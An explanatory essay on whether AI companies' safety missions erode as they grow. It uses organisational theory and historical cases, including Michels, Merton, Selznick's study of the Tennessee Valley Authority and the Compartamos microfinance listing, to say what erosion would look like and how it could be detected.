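# Do the safety missions of AI companies erode as the companies grow and commercialise?

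## What counts as erosion of a safety mission

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems made promises about safety when they were small. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit funded by donations. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a charter that says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind and xAI, which are both part of larger companies, made their own promises. Large investments followed. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI within a few months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

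Outsiders can check little of what happens inside an AI laboratory, so it matters whether the company's safety promises survive its growth. People treat the mission as a reason to let the company police itself, to work there, or to hope that it reaches a dangerous capability before a less careful rival does. If missions erode steadily, that reason gets weaker every year, and the people relying on it should know how fast.

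Erosion here means a lasting fall in the weight a company gives to safety when safety conflicts with growth, revenue or speed. That weight is how much delay or lost revenue the company will accept for a given reduction in risk. Much of what people call selling out doesn't count as erosion, including launching a product, taking investors' money, or making a bad decision and reversing it a month later. But a safety mission can erode even while the company triples its safety staff, if the staff now lose arguments they used to win.

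Safety can also become more expensive as a company grows, even if the company is still willing to give up as much money for it. A month's delay costs a start-up without customers very little, but may cost a company with billions in sales a great deal. A company that cares about safety as much as it ever did will therefore choose it less often as it grows. Strictly speaking, this isn't erosion, although it can expose people to as much risk as erosion would.

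### How means turn into ends

People have suspected for more than a century that organisations drift from their aims. The sociologist Robert Michels had been an official of the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest and richest socialist party in the world. In a 1911 book, he argued that a small group of officials ruled the party, even though it wanted to bring democracy to the German state.

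Michels argues in *Oligarchy* (1970), a reprint of extracts from his book, that ten thousand members cannot meet in one place and debate, so they delegate. At first they control their delegates closely. The early leagues of Italian farm workers elected a chief only by a four-fifths majority, and the chief could not open wage negotiations without a written authority that every member had signed. But the work comes to require law, oratory and a detailed knowledge of the organisation's affairs, and the party starts paying people to do it full time. From 1906 the German party had a school in Berlin to train them, and of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 either already held a post in the movement or got one as soon as the course ended. Meanwhile, the members get only summary reports, and their control over the leaders becomes "purely fictitious".

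Once power has shifted to a party's leaders, its aims give way too. Tolbert and Hiatt's *On Organizations and Oligarchies* explains this through the officials' pay. People whose living depends on the party have a strong reason to avoid anything that might lead the state to break it up, even if the party's own programme demands it. Sociologists call this goal displacement, the process by which means, such as rules, funding or survival, replace the goal they once served. It can happen without bad intent, and Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* points out that Michels credited the leaders with the best intentions. Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, though their doctrine suggested that they should. Michels added a chapter on the war to *Political Parties* (1915), the English edition of his book, where he gave the same explanation,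 that the parties depended on the national state for their existence and so could not defy it.

Michels's mentor, Max Weber, raised a serious objection in a letter of December 1910. Michels had assumed that the workers wanted a revolution and that their leaders were betraying them. If most members instead preferred better living conditions, the officials who quietly shelved the revolution were doing what the members wanted, and no goal had been displaced. Drochon thinks the evidence on the party's rank and file favours Weber here. The same problem applies to any claim that a company's safety mission has eroded. Such a claim needs a fixed baseline of what the company promised and how it behaved when the promise was new, because without one a critic can measure the company against a goal it never had.

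The American sociologist Robert Merton gave a different account of how goal displacement happens in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). The process has four steps.

1. A bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it trains its officials to be devoted to the rules. It trains in more devotion than the work strictly needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load.
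2. The devotion moves from the purpose to the rules, which officials come to treat as absolute.
3. A case turns up that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, and the officials cannot adapt to it.
4. The habits that make the office efficient in general thus make it fail in that particular case.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. He had spent part of that time on Byrd's expedition, on a ship under the American flag and at a base called Little America. The naturalisation bureau decided it could not treat Little America as American soil, so it counted Balchen as having been out of the country, and he did not qualify.

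Michels's officials are protecting their salaries. Merton's may have something to protect too, but Merton thought they resisted change more from pride of craft than from self-interest, because they believe in the rules. That matters for AI companies because much of what they promise takes the form of rules. A safety framework, for example, is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A company's staff could run every test on the list and file every report on time while the worst danger has moved to something the list doesn't cover. The company would have kept its promise and be no safer for it. A company that drops a useless test has broken a rule but may still have served the rule's purpose. A broken promise is therefore a reason to look closer, but it isn't enough to settle whether a mission has eroded.

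Later work on organisations describes three main ways this kind of loss happens. In cooptation, an organisation takes outside groups into its decision-making to win their support, but gives them influence over policy in return. In resource dependence, whoever controls a resource essential to the organisation gains power over its decisions. In professionalisation, paid career staff replace founders and volunteers, and bring the standards and incentives of their occupation.

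### What a company says it is for, and what it pursues

To judge whether an organisation's goals have been displaced, we need to know its original goals, and its own statements are a poor guide to them. Charles Perrow, another American sociologist, distinguished official goals from operative goals in a 1961 paper. Official goals are those an organisation states in its charter, annual reports and public statements, while operative goals are those it actually pursues, as shown by its budgets and decisions.

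Official goals are vague on purpose, especially about which goal takes priority when two conflict. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) gives the example "All Americans are entitled to health care", which offends nobody because it leaves out where the money will come from and what will go unfunded as a result. An operative goal specifies both, and so draws opposition. For an AI company, "We will develop AI safely" is an official goal. An operative one would be "We will hold back a finished model for three months, and lose the sales, if outside testers ask us to", provided that the company then does it.

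Operative goals can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. Kerr describes an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but not overpayments, so new clerks soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Perrow explained operative goals by who holds power. An organisation has to raise capital, win legitimacy, find skills and coordinate its work, and the people who handle the most pressing of these tasks tend to gain power and set the operative goals. By this account, a laboratory that once lacked scientists and now lacks capital will drift towards the priorities of the people who can raise it, even if its charter stays the same.

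Management researchers use the term mission drift for a growing gap between an organisation's stated mission and what it does. Mission drift overlaps with erosion, but the two differ when a company rewrites its mission to match its conduct. The rewrite closes the gap and so ends the drift, but the original mission has still eroded.

Some founders have tried to prevent this through their company's legal form. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, the state whose law governs many American companies, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Courts won't second-guess a business decision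 that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, and the people whom the purpose is supposed to benefit have no right to sue, so the form lets directors put safety first but does little to make them do so.

### Four places to look

A company's mission statements, safety frameworks and executives' speeches are the easiest place to start looking for erosion, because they are dated and anyone can compare two versions. But wording is also the easiest thing to change, in either direction, and a company's safety mission can erode badly while its wording stays the same.

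Formal control consists of the powers to appoint directors, dismiss the chief executive and stop a release. Changing who holds these powers takes votes, contracts and filings, so such a change is more informative than a new slogan. But formal powers may not work in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors responsible for the dismissal lost their seats.

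Resources and staff are another kind of evidence. They include how much computing power and how many people work on safety, who leaves, and whose money pays for it all. These come closer to Perrow's operative goals, but they are harder to interpret than they seem. The safety team's share of staff can fall because the sales department grew. Companies also choose what to count as safety work, so the same budget line can cover both teaching a chatbot to avoid insults and finding out whether a model will deceive its makers.

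The last place to look is decisions in which the safe choice required a sacrifice, such as a delayed release or a refused contract. These decisions are the strongest evidence because only they directly show how much a company will give up for safety. When the safe choice is also the profitable one, a company will make it whether or not it cares about safety, so an observer learns nothing about its priorities.

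Such decisions are also the rarest evidence, because real conflicts are infrequent and companies settle most of them in private. Outsiders rarely learn of a model that a company never released or a warning that a manager overruled. Even when a delay becomes public, they seldom know how much it cost the company, or whether the product was simply late. To show that a company gives safety less weight than it once did, one also needs at least two decisions, years apart, with similar risks and similar commercial stakes. A young company may have no such pair. Most arguments about erosion therefore rely on evidence about words, control and staffing, and their conclusions have to be correspondingly modest.

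### What "predictable" would mean

Saying that erosion is predictable is a stronger claim than saying after the fact that a company was always going to sell out. It requires specifying the direction of change, the conditions that speed up or slow down erosion, and the signs that precede it.

"Amoral drift" is a good example of the first two. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the professors who coined the term, predict that public companies will abandon their social commitments over time. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and raise its profits by making it dirty. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the matter, feels no responsibility for the result, and accepts the offer. Boards anticipate this and make their companies dirty first to keep control. Drift should therefore be slower where shareholders have less power, for instance where a board resembles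 that of a charitable foundation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* disputes this for AI companies. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders but then gave employees and big technology suppliers large stakes in future profits, so the pressure comes from them instead. Both accounts predict drift but differ on whether a shielded board slows it, which can be checked.

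Michels's law shows what happens without conditions. "Who says organization, says oligarchy" leaves no room for exceptions, and there is at least one well-known exception, the American printers' union, which kept two rival parties and real elections for decades. Tolbert and Hiatt report the features that researchers credited for it, among them referendums, direct election of leaders and a small gap in pay between officials and members. Nobody can say how much each feature contributed. Still, "slower where leaders earn about what members earn" is a far more useful claim than an iron law. (The law is softer in the original anyway: Drochon notes that the German sentence speaks of a tendency to oligarchy.)

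Worse, no behaviour by leaders could have counted against Michels's theory. He called them oligarchs if they overrode the members, and also if they gave way, because he held that they were then feigning submission to keep their posts.

Critics of AI companies may make the same move, treating a release as a sign of greed and a delay as a bid for publicity. For example, if companies faithful to their safety mission delay a risky release six times in ten, and eroded companies delay one time in ten, then a delay multiplies the odds that a company is faithful by six. If eroded companies delay just as often, for the publicity, then a delay is not evidence either way. A critic who believes this can't cite releases as evidence of erosion either, since both kinds of company would release equally often. The claim that erosion "will happen eventually" has a similar problem unless it comes with a date,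 because no observation could count against it.

A warning sign is a publicly observable change that tends to come before decisions that put other goals ahead of safety. Someone has to identify it as a sign before those decisions are made, and it has to be less common at companies that don't make such decisions. For example, departures of senior safety researchers would be a poor warning sign if these researchers left every laboratory at the same rate.

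### Other explanations of an abandoned promise

When a company drops a commitment, erosion is one reading among several, and the company will usually offer another.

A company that drops a safety promise may have learned that the old rule didn't reduce risk, or that a different rule would work better. In that case, one expects to see the evidence and a replacement aimed at the same danger. The promise may instead have rested on a condition that no longer holds, such as an expected law that never passed. Competition may also have forced the change. This case can overlap with erosion, because competition can make safety harder to maintain for a company that cares as much as before, and can also lead a company to care less over the years. A company that still cares as much should welcome rules that bind everyone, and should restore the promise when the pressure lifts. Finally, safety may never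 have been the real priority. Then there was nothing to erode, and the early record should contain no case in which the company made a sacrifice for safety that it could have avoided.

A hypothetical company's safety framework promises ninety days of outside testing before any major release. In its fourth year, the company cuts this to thirty, saying that in all eight tests so far, the testers found every serious fault within twenty-five days. Those results give it a legitimate reason for the change, but commercial pressure would explain the change equally well, because a rival had released a comparable model six weeks earlier and customers were leaving.

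We can't tell from the text of the new policy which explanation is right. The dates might help. If the pattern was already clear after the fifth test, but the company kept to ninety days until its rival's model began to draw customers away, then the lesson was true but probably wasn't why the company shortened the period. The company's response to the next awkward result would help more. If testers still working on a later model after its release found a serious fault on day forty, a company that had shortened the period because of what it learned from the tests would have a reason to lengthen it again, even though this would slow the next launch.

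## Cooptation at the Tennessee Valley Authority

Outsiders can seldom see why an organisation changed a policy, but the sociologist Philip Selznick did fieldwork inside the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1942 and 1943. The American government had set up the agency to develop a poor river basin in the South. Selznick was a student of Merton's and shared his interest in unintended consequences. The idea of cooptation comes from the resulting book, *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Selznick defined it as an organisation taking in outsiders to avert a threat to its stability or existence (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*).

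Congress created TVA in May 1933 to work on problems ranging from flood control and electricity to malaria and soil erosion. Erosion had damaged or ruined seven million acres of farmland, and income per head was 44 per cent of the national average, according to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*. But private power companies did not want a public competitor, and other federal agencies wanted parts of TVA's work. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*, a magazine essay on TVA's director David Lilienthal, describes how Roosevelt's interior secretary tried to fold that work into his own department. TVA belonged to no department that could defend it, so it needed allies in the valley and in Congress.

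### The bargain over agriculture

TVA made fertiliser in a munitions plant it had inherited from the First World War, and it wanted farmers to try the product. It paid the region's land-grant colleges under contract to run trials on farms, instead of hiring its own advisers. These were state colleges of agriculture that Congress had endowed with public land in the nineteenth century, and they already had agents in the counties who advised farmers. The agents chose the farms and supervised the trials.

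The TVA's ties to the colleges also connected it to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that had grown out of the local groups sponsoring the county agents. The Federation mainly represented better-off commercial farmers and had influence in Congress.

The colleges also had an ally on TVA's three-man board, Harcourt Morgan, who had been president of the University of Tennessee, itself a land-grant institution, since 1919. The other directors largely left agriculture to him, and he stayed on the board until 1948. Many of his agricultural staff had come from the colleges and shared their outlook.

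Both sides benefited. TVA got a field staff that farmers already knew, and allies in the state capitals and in Washington. The colleges got money, free fertiliser to distribute, and some assurance that TVA would not build a rival service. They were open about their satisfaction. Their own appraisal of the arrangement, which Ball compiled in *Study of the work of the land-grant colleges in the Tennessee Valley*, has a section on "mutual advantages".

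### What TVA gave up

The farm programme served the people the colleges already served. A trial farm needed an owner who could follow a plan for several years and bear some risk, so county agents tended to pick established landowners. Tenants and sharecroppers, among the valley's poorest people, got much less. Southern states ran separate land-grant colleges for Black students, and TVA ran its farm programme through the white ones. TVA had handed the programme to institutions that already favoured prosperous white farmers, so nobody at TVA had to decide to favour them.

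The alliance then drew TVA, a New Deal agency, into siding with the New Deal's opponents against the agencies whose aims were closest to its own. The Farm Bureau wanted to get rid of the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that lent money to poor farmers and resettled some of them on better land. Holley's *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* credits that agency and its predecessor with one of the New Deal's best records of treating Black people equitably. TVA's allies were also in conflict with the Soil Conservation Service, which bypassed the colleges' agents by sending its own technicians to farms. Selznick found that TVA's agricultural staff would not work with the Farm Security Administration and tried to keep the Soil Conservation Service out of the valley.

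TVA's agricultural staff argued that farmers were too poor to maintain erosion works unless their incomes rose first, so fertiliser had to come before terraces. The Soil Conservation Service answered that most farmers could not protect their land without technical help covering the whole farm. TVA may have been right, but its position also suited the colleges. The disagreement lasted, and around 1950 every valley county in Alabama had a soil conservation district, but only some of those in Tennessee and North Carolina did. Neither TVA nor the colleges had promoted the districts.

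The most telling change was in the policy on reservoir land. TVA had to buy the land its dams would flood, and at first it also bought a wide margin above the waterline for conservation and public recreation. The agricultural staff objected that this took good farmland out of production. The board gave way and bought less, which left more of the new shoreline in private hands. TVA had delegated fertiliser trials to the colleges, but their influence had spread to how much land the public should own, a decision the board had never delegated.

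### Formal and informal cooptation

Selznick distinguished two forms of cooptation. In formal cooptation, the organisation gives outsiders a visible role but keeps control of decisions. It does this to look legitimate or to reach the public through those outsiders. TVA did this with the county farmers' associations, which on paper helped to run the trials and lease out its spare land, though the county agent usually made the decisions. Such bodies share the burdens and symbols of authority "without an actual transfer of power" (Selznick, quoted in Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, *Dusty Books?*, 2018).

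In informal cooptation, an organisation shares real power with people strong enough to hurt it, without publicising it. According to Hinings and colleagues, a public agency has a reason to keep such a concession quiet because there is something illegitimate about its yielding to a private interest.

Counting seats would therefore overstate the farmers' associations' influence at TVA and understate that of the Farm Bureau, which had no seat. The distinction between formal position and real power isn't perfectly clean, though, because Harcourt Morgan had both as a TVA director. TVA did not admit how far his power reached beyond farming.

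Later writers sometimes leave out how cooptation changes the organisation that uses it. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter on Selznick's legacy, describes cooptation as a way for leaders to invite others to share power while keeping their own hold on it. That description fits the farmers' associations but not the colleges, where the TVA was the one that changed.

Selznick thought that informal cooptation changes an organisation's character, by which he meant the settled commitments that make some courses of action easy and others nearly impossible. Allies with real power place their own people in the organisation. These people sincerely see their old institution's interests as the organisation's own, and they bring its friendships and feuds with them. Each alliance makes it harder for the organisation to change course. TVA could not make peace with the Farm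 Security Administration without offending the colleges, and it could not break with them because it would have lost its field staff in the counties. An advisory committee is easier to get rid of, because little depends on it.

### The grass-roots doctrine

TVA had a doctrine that made all this look like principle. Under this doctrine, a federal agency should work at the "grass roots" by making its decisions in the region, through existing institutions and with the people taking part. Lilienthal made the doctrine famous in *Democracy on the March* (1944).

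The grass-roots doctrine did not define "the people" or say which institutions represented them. If the land-grant colleges counted, giving them the farm programme was grass-roots democracy, and anyone who objected seemed to oppose democracy. A TVA employee who worried about sharecroppers could not point to a specific commitment that the agency had broken, such as a promise to run half the trials on tenant farms. Perrow described official goals as vague in this way, and the vagueness let TVA change its aims without changing its stated doctrine.

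Asterisk calls Lilienthal's book propaganda, written to protect TVA's independence by presenting political bargains as if they followed from high ideals. It points out that TVA built its dams with its own staff, chosen by rigorous tests and kept under tight central control, but worked with local institutions on parks and libraries. So TVA decentralised mainly the work that posed the least risk to its leaders.

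The doctrine that TVA used to defend itself against outsiders also misled its own staff, who came to believe that vision and improvisation explained their success. According to Asterisk, this self-image contributed to the agency's troubles in the 1970s, when loose engineering habits led to large cost overruns and serious safety violations at its nuclear plants.

### Colignon's objection

In *Power Plays* (1997), the sociologist Richard Colignon re-examines the same history and objects that Selznick describes an organisation adapting smoothly to its surroundings, with hardly any people in the story. Colignon puts political conflict at the centre instead. Betz had already reported in 1964 that many critics accused Selznick of treating organisations as if they were real beings.

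Rachel Parker-Gwin's 1998 review of Colignon's book sets out his argument. The 1933 Act was a compromise between people who wanted a strong state to plan the economy and those who mainly wanted to break the power of big business, and it did not settle what TVA was for. Arthur Morgan, the first chairman and no relation of Harcourt's, wanted to develop the whole basin for the general welfare. Lilienthal wanted cheap public electricity. *FDR's Utopian*, a biography of Arthur Morgan, recounts that the two were fighting over the power programme within months. President Roosevelt held a hearing at the White House in early 1938 and then removed Morgan. Colignon thinks the outcome could have been different. Lilienthal was a better politician, but he also benefited from powerful friends in Congress, favourable Supreme Court rulings and a changing economy.

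This most weakens Selznick's claim that the colleges deflected TVA from its goals, because the directors never agreed on what those goals were. Weber made the same complaint against Michels. Giving up public shoreline and broad conservation was a great loss judged by Arthur Morgan's goals for TVA, but a rather small one judged by Lilienthal's.

The board fight also suggests a simpler reason for the concession. On a board of three, Lilienthal needed one more vote to beat the chairman, and Harcourt Morgan usually supplied it. Lilienthal left agriculture to him partly to keep that vote. The threat that cooptation averted may have come from within the board as much as from the valley.

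TVA still changed its land policy in the colleges' favour and fought their rivals, however the colleges came by their power. But Colignon weakens the suggestion that an organisation in TVA's position was bound to do so. With a different third director, the board might have kept its wide margins.

Cooptation is also a limited explanation of TVA's later history. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) attributes TVA's present troubles to changes in how it is funded and run, and the land-grant colleges play no part in that explanation. Amendments in 1959 and 1998 made TVA fund itself, which loosened Congress's control, and reforms in 2005 were meant to make it run more like a private corporation. TVA now supplies electricity to about ten million people. Its power is cheaper and cleaner than that of the investor-owned utilities in its region, but it has resisted wind and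 solar power and planned one of the country's largest expansions of gas.

### A mission lost, or partly traded away

Lilienthal's defenders can argue that TVA was right to compromise on its farm programme to protect its power programme. Private utilities were trying to destroy the agency, and might have succeeded with the farm lobby's help. TVA kept its power programme, which worked. Households in Tennessee paid over five cents per kilowatt hour in 1933, and *TVA After 40 Years* puts the price in 1972 at about a quarter of that. If cheap electricity was the main goal, a weaker farm programme may have been worth accepting.

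This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the concession secured the protection, which nobody can show. The Farm Bureau's members wanted cheap electricity too, and might have defended TVA without being given a say over its shoreline.

A deliberate trade should also have limits, because leaders who give up one goal to protect another know what they are conceding and notice when the other side takes more. Under TVA's official doctrine, there was no bargain to keep track of, and the concession spread from fertiliser trials to reservoir land and relations with other agencies. The tenants and Black farmers who bore much of the harm had no part in making the bargain.

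At first, TVA's leaders still wanted public shoreline but feared the farm lobby's votes, so conservation had become politically riskier without mattering less to them. Once people who thought public shoreline wasted farmland were running the department, conservation also became less important within TVA, and that change would probably outlast the lobby's threat. TVA therefore seems to have traded away part of its mission at the start and then lost more than it had traded. The mission survived in electricity but eroded in agriculture and conservation, at least measured against the aims of Arthur Morgan and the early land policy.

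Selznick's later position leaves room for this mixed verdict. In a talk fifty years after the book, reprinted as Selznick (2015) in *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, he warned against letting cooptation compromise "too many" of an organisation's positive goals, which implies that he could accept some compromise.

### What cooptation predicts

Outsiders can check the theory's predictions, whether the organisation builds dams or AI models. Cooptation predicts that an outside group's influence will depend on how much damage it could do to the organisation, rather than how much the organisation's decisions affect it. In the valley, the Farm Bureau was among the groups that could do the most damage to the TVA, while the sharecroppers were among those most affected by its decisions.

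If cooptation is occurring, policy should change first on questions that matter a lot to the ally but little to the organisation's leaders. Concessions should then spread to related questions outside the original deal. The main programme should change last, if at all. The organisation should also become less friendly towards its ally's rivals, even those that share its own aims, and people from the ally should start working in the departments that handle these questions. New advisory councils should make little difference unless they can block decisions.

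The colleges can't have caused TVA to buy less reservoir land if it had already started doing so before they gained their influence. And if dam-building agencies with no ties to the colleges cut their purchases at the same time, the cost of land or a change in the law would be a better explanation than cooptation.

The clearest evidence against cooptation would be a decision that hurt the ally on something it cared about. If the board had kept its wide margins over Harcourt Morgan's objections, or worked openly with the Farm Security Administration while the Farm Bureau was attacking it, we would have to conclude that the colleges were little more than contractors with a good deal. A single such decision could be for show if the ally didn't mind losing, but several on matters where the ally had fought hard would be difficult to reconcile with the theory.

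## Dependence on funders in microfinance and hospitals

The land-grant colleges had influence over TVA because they supplied field staff that it could not easily find elsewhere. A funder can gain similar influence without placing its own people inside the organisation. Managers who know that next year's budget depends on one donor can usually guess what the donor would dislike, and they avoid proposing it.

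### What gives a funder power

The sociologist Richard Emerson defined dependence and power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). One party, A, depends on another, B, to the extent that A wants something B can provide and has trouble getting it elsewhere. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. Emerson's central claim is that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. So a party has power only over those who depend on it. A bank may dictate terms to a builder who can't borrow elsewhere, but not to one with five loan offers.

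By this definition, B's power over A can be seen only when B asks for something that A would rather not do. A funder that has never made a demand may have no power, or so much that nobody acts against its wishes. The power also extends beyond what the two sides exchange. For example, a charity that needs a donor's money for its clinics may give in to the donor on whom it hires.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied this reasoning to whole organisations. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, their theory holds that an organisation depends more on a supplier when the resource is more important, when the supplier has more discretion over who gets it, and when control over it is more concentrated. Electricity, for example, may be a small part of a hospital's budget, but it is important because the hospital can't run without it. Discretion matters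 because a funder can't threaten to stop paying if a contract obliges it to pay.

Concentration is the easiest of these to measure. If a charity gets 70 per cent of its income from one funder, 20 per cent from another and 10 per cent from a third, its concentration index is the sum of the squared shares, 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. A charity with five equal funders has an index of 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal funders, about 1.9 for the first charity and 5 for the second.

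The index can mislead, though. If the 70 per cent funder has signed a ten-year contract and the 10 per cent funder decides each year whether to keep paying for the charity's only laboratory, the small funder may have more influence. A charity with five equal funders and no savings may not survive losing any one of them. And if all five want the same thing, they push the charity in the same direction as a single funder would, even though the index is low.

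### Ways to resist, and giving in

Emerson derived four ways for the weaker party to restore the balance. It can want the resource less, or find other sources. It can make the stronger party value the relationship more, for instance by giving it status. Or it can bargain jointly with others who depend on the same party. Organisations use versions of all four. They diversify their income, merge with a supplier or a rival, or give the funder a seat on the board. Giving the funder a seat is cooptation in Selznick's sense and has the same drawback. Scott and Davis note in their textbook on organisations that growth also helps, because larger firms can better resist immediate pressure and have more time to respond to threats.

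A weaker party can also make its dependence less painful without reducing it, by changing its own values until it no longer minds what the stronger party asks for. Emerson called this cost reduction. A charity might accept a donor's condition reluctantly in the first year and regard it as good practice by the fifth. It still depends on the donor as much as before, so the donor can still make new demands. Cost reduction can also turn outside pressure on a company into erosion of its mission, because a company that has come to share its funder's values would make the same choice even if the funder were gone.

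This theory is easy to apply after the fact because almost any concession involves someone who controls a resource. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, cite Pfeffer's own worry that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. Testing it requires organisations that report what they do for their mission as well as what they earn. Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, come closer to this than most.

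### The Compartamos listing

Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican charity lending mainly to poor women in the countryside. CGAP (2007), a donors' group that is hosted by the World Bank and had funded the charity, published a case study of what happened next. By 2000 the charity had received $4.3 million in grants and soft loans, and had 60,000 borrowers. That year, the charity and other investors set up a for-profit finance company to raise commercial money. Development agencies and social investors lent the new company more than $45 million, and it later raised about $70 million in bonds and $65 million from commercial lenders. By the end of 2006 it had a banking licence and 616,000 borrowers.

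Compartamos appeared not to depend on any one funder, since it had many lenders and kept more than 80 per cent of its profits to finance growth. Its owners also seemed well suited to protecting its mission, because bodies with a development mission held 68 per cent of the shares. The original charity held 39.2 per cent, the American nonprofit ACCION 18.1 per cent, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, 10.6 per cent.

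Borrowers paid for that independence through high interest rates. In 2005 Compartamos earned interest of 86 per cent a year on its loans, and a tax of about 15 per cent brought the rate that clients paid to over 100 per cent. The median microfinance lender earned 31 per cent. Much of the gap came from Compartamos's smaller loans, since a loan officer's visit costs about as much for a small loan as for a large one. Its operating costs were 36 cents per dollar lent, against a median of 15 cents. That still left about 50 cents of interest per dollar to cover the lender's own borrowing, bad debts, tax and profit. Shareholders earned an average of over 53 per cent a year on the book value of their shares, and CGAP concluded that Compartamos charged considerably more than it needed to cover its costs.

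In April 2007 Compartamos's shareholders sold 30 per cent of the bank on the stock market for about $450 million. They had paid about $6 million for all of their shares, so they had earned roughly 100 per cent a year for eight years. About $150 million of the proceeds went to private shareholders, who included directors and managers. MFTransparency's *What do IPOs bring to microfinance?* points out that the bank received nothing, because the owners sold only existing shares.

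Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladeshi economist who won the Nobel peace prize for popularising microfinance, was furious. In an interview in NextBillion's *Online Extra*, he said that microcredit "was created to fight the money lender, not to become the money lender". MicroCapital reported that he also classed lenders as loan sharks if they charged more than 15 percentage points above their own cost of funds.

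Compartamos fails this test, but it would have failed even with no profit, because its operating costs alone came to 36 points. CGAP points out that hiring a loan officer costs much more in Mexico than in Bangladesh, where Yunus worked. A limit of 15 points would have forced Compartamos to make larger loans, probably to richer people, or to close.

Compartamos's defenders argued that profit had enabled it to reach so many people. The number of borrowers grew by 24 per cent a year from 1996 to 2000 and by 46 per cent a year from 2000 to 2006, according to *To whom should we be fair?* (Ashta and Hudon, 2009). CGAP accepted that Compartamos couldn't have grown so fast without a commercial strategy, and that everyone involved had expected private investors to profit eventually, but it objected to the size of the profits. If they had been two-thirds lower, shareholders would still have earned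 about 20 per cent a year.

Ashta and Hudon describe the strategy as favouring shareholders and, to a lesser extent, future borrowers, at the expense of current ones. The growth argument is a reasonable defence of the high rates, because retained profits funded new loans, but a poor defence of the share sale, which did not fund any.

CGAP's study raised the question, also picked out by Salon (2007), of why owners with a development mission let this happen when they held two-thirds of the shares. Ashta and Hudon observe that donors lose their influence once they have given their money, unless they are expected to give again, which may be part of the answer. But these owners still had votes. They also received about two-thirds of the sale proceeds, some $300 million, which they could spend on other good works. A nonprofit that owns a profitable company has a reason not to ask it to earn less,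 and that reason gets stronger as the company grows.

It is less clear that the mission eroded. Compartamos's loans were still tiny in 2005, and CGAP reports that its interest yields were even higher in earlier years. So the stock market listing can't have caused the high rates, though it drew attention to them. Ashta and Hudon write that the controversy then forced managers to cut rates. The cuts can't have hurt shareholders much, because MicroCapital gives a return on equity of 55 per cent for 2008, when the bank had 1.2 million borrowers.

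### Whether microlenders leave the poor behind

Compartamos became famous because it was extreme, so it isn't a guide to what usually happens. Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch published the first large comparison across countries in 2007. It covered 124 lenders in 49 countries and used average loan size as the main sign of how poor the clients were. According to Mersland and Strøm's *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), which reports a later and larger study, the 2007 study found that lenders could stay true to their mission even while pursuing financial goals aggressively.

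Mersland and Strøm studied 379 lenders in 74 countries, using rating agencies' reports with data from 1998 to 2008. Their main measure of mission drift was average loan size, on the reasoning that poorer people take smaller loans. They also looked at whether a lender dealt with groups or individuals, whether it served mainly rural or urban customers, and whether it favoured women.

The study found no general mission drift among microfinance lenders. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income per head in developing countries roughly doubled over about the same period. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Group lending and rural lending both increased. Of the measures studied, only the preference for lending to women weakened.

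But lenders that made more profit per client did make larger loans. A simplified version of Mersland and Strøm's model, leaving out deposits and risk, shows why:

average loan = (profit per client + cost per client) ÷ margin per dollar lent

Suppose a lender spends $50 a year on each client and earns a margin of 25 cents per dollar lent. It breaks even with an average loan of $200. If its investors want $25 of profit per client, the average loan has to rise to $300, which probably means finding richer clients. But if the lender cuts its costs to $25 per client, it can pay its investors and go back to $200 loans.

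In the data, cost per client had a larger effect on loan size than profit per client did (0.85 against 0.54 on a standardised scale). Mersland and Strøm conclude that the profit motive pushes lenders away from the poor, but falling costs can cancel this out.

The formula also shows that loan size can fail to detect drift. The lender could keep its costs at $50 and its loans at $200, and still make $25 per client, by raising its margin to 37.5 cents per dollar lent. Compartamos did roughly this. Loan size would stay the same, but the margin the poor paid over the cost of funds would rise by half.

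Average loan size can also rise for good reasons. Clients whose businesses succeed borrow more, and a lender may add richer clients without dropping any poor ones. Armendáriz and Szafarz assume the link between small loans and poverty for the sake of argument. Mersland and Strøm suggest better measures, including the share of clients below a poverty line and the average loan to new customers.

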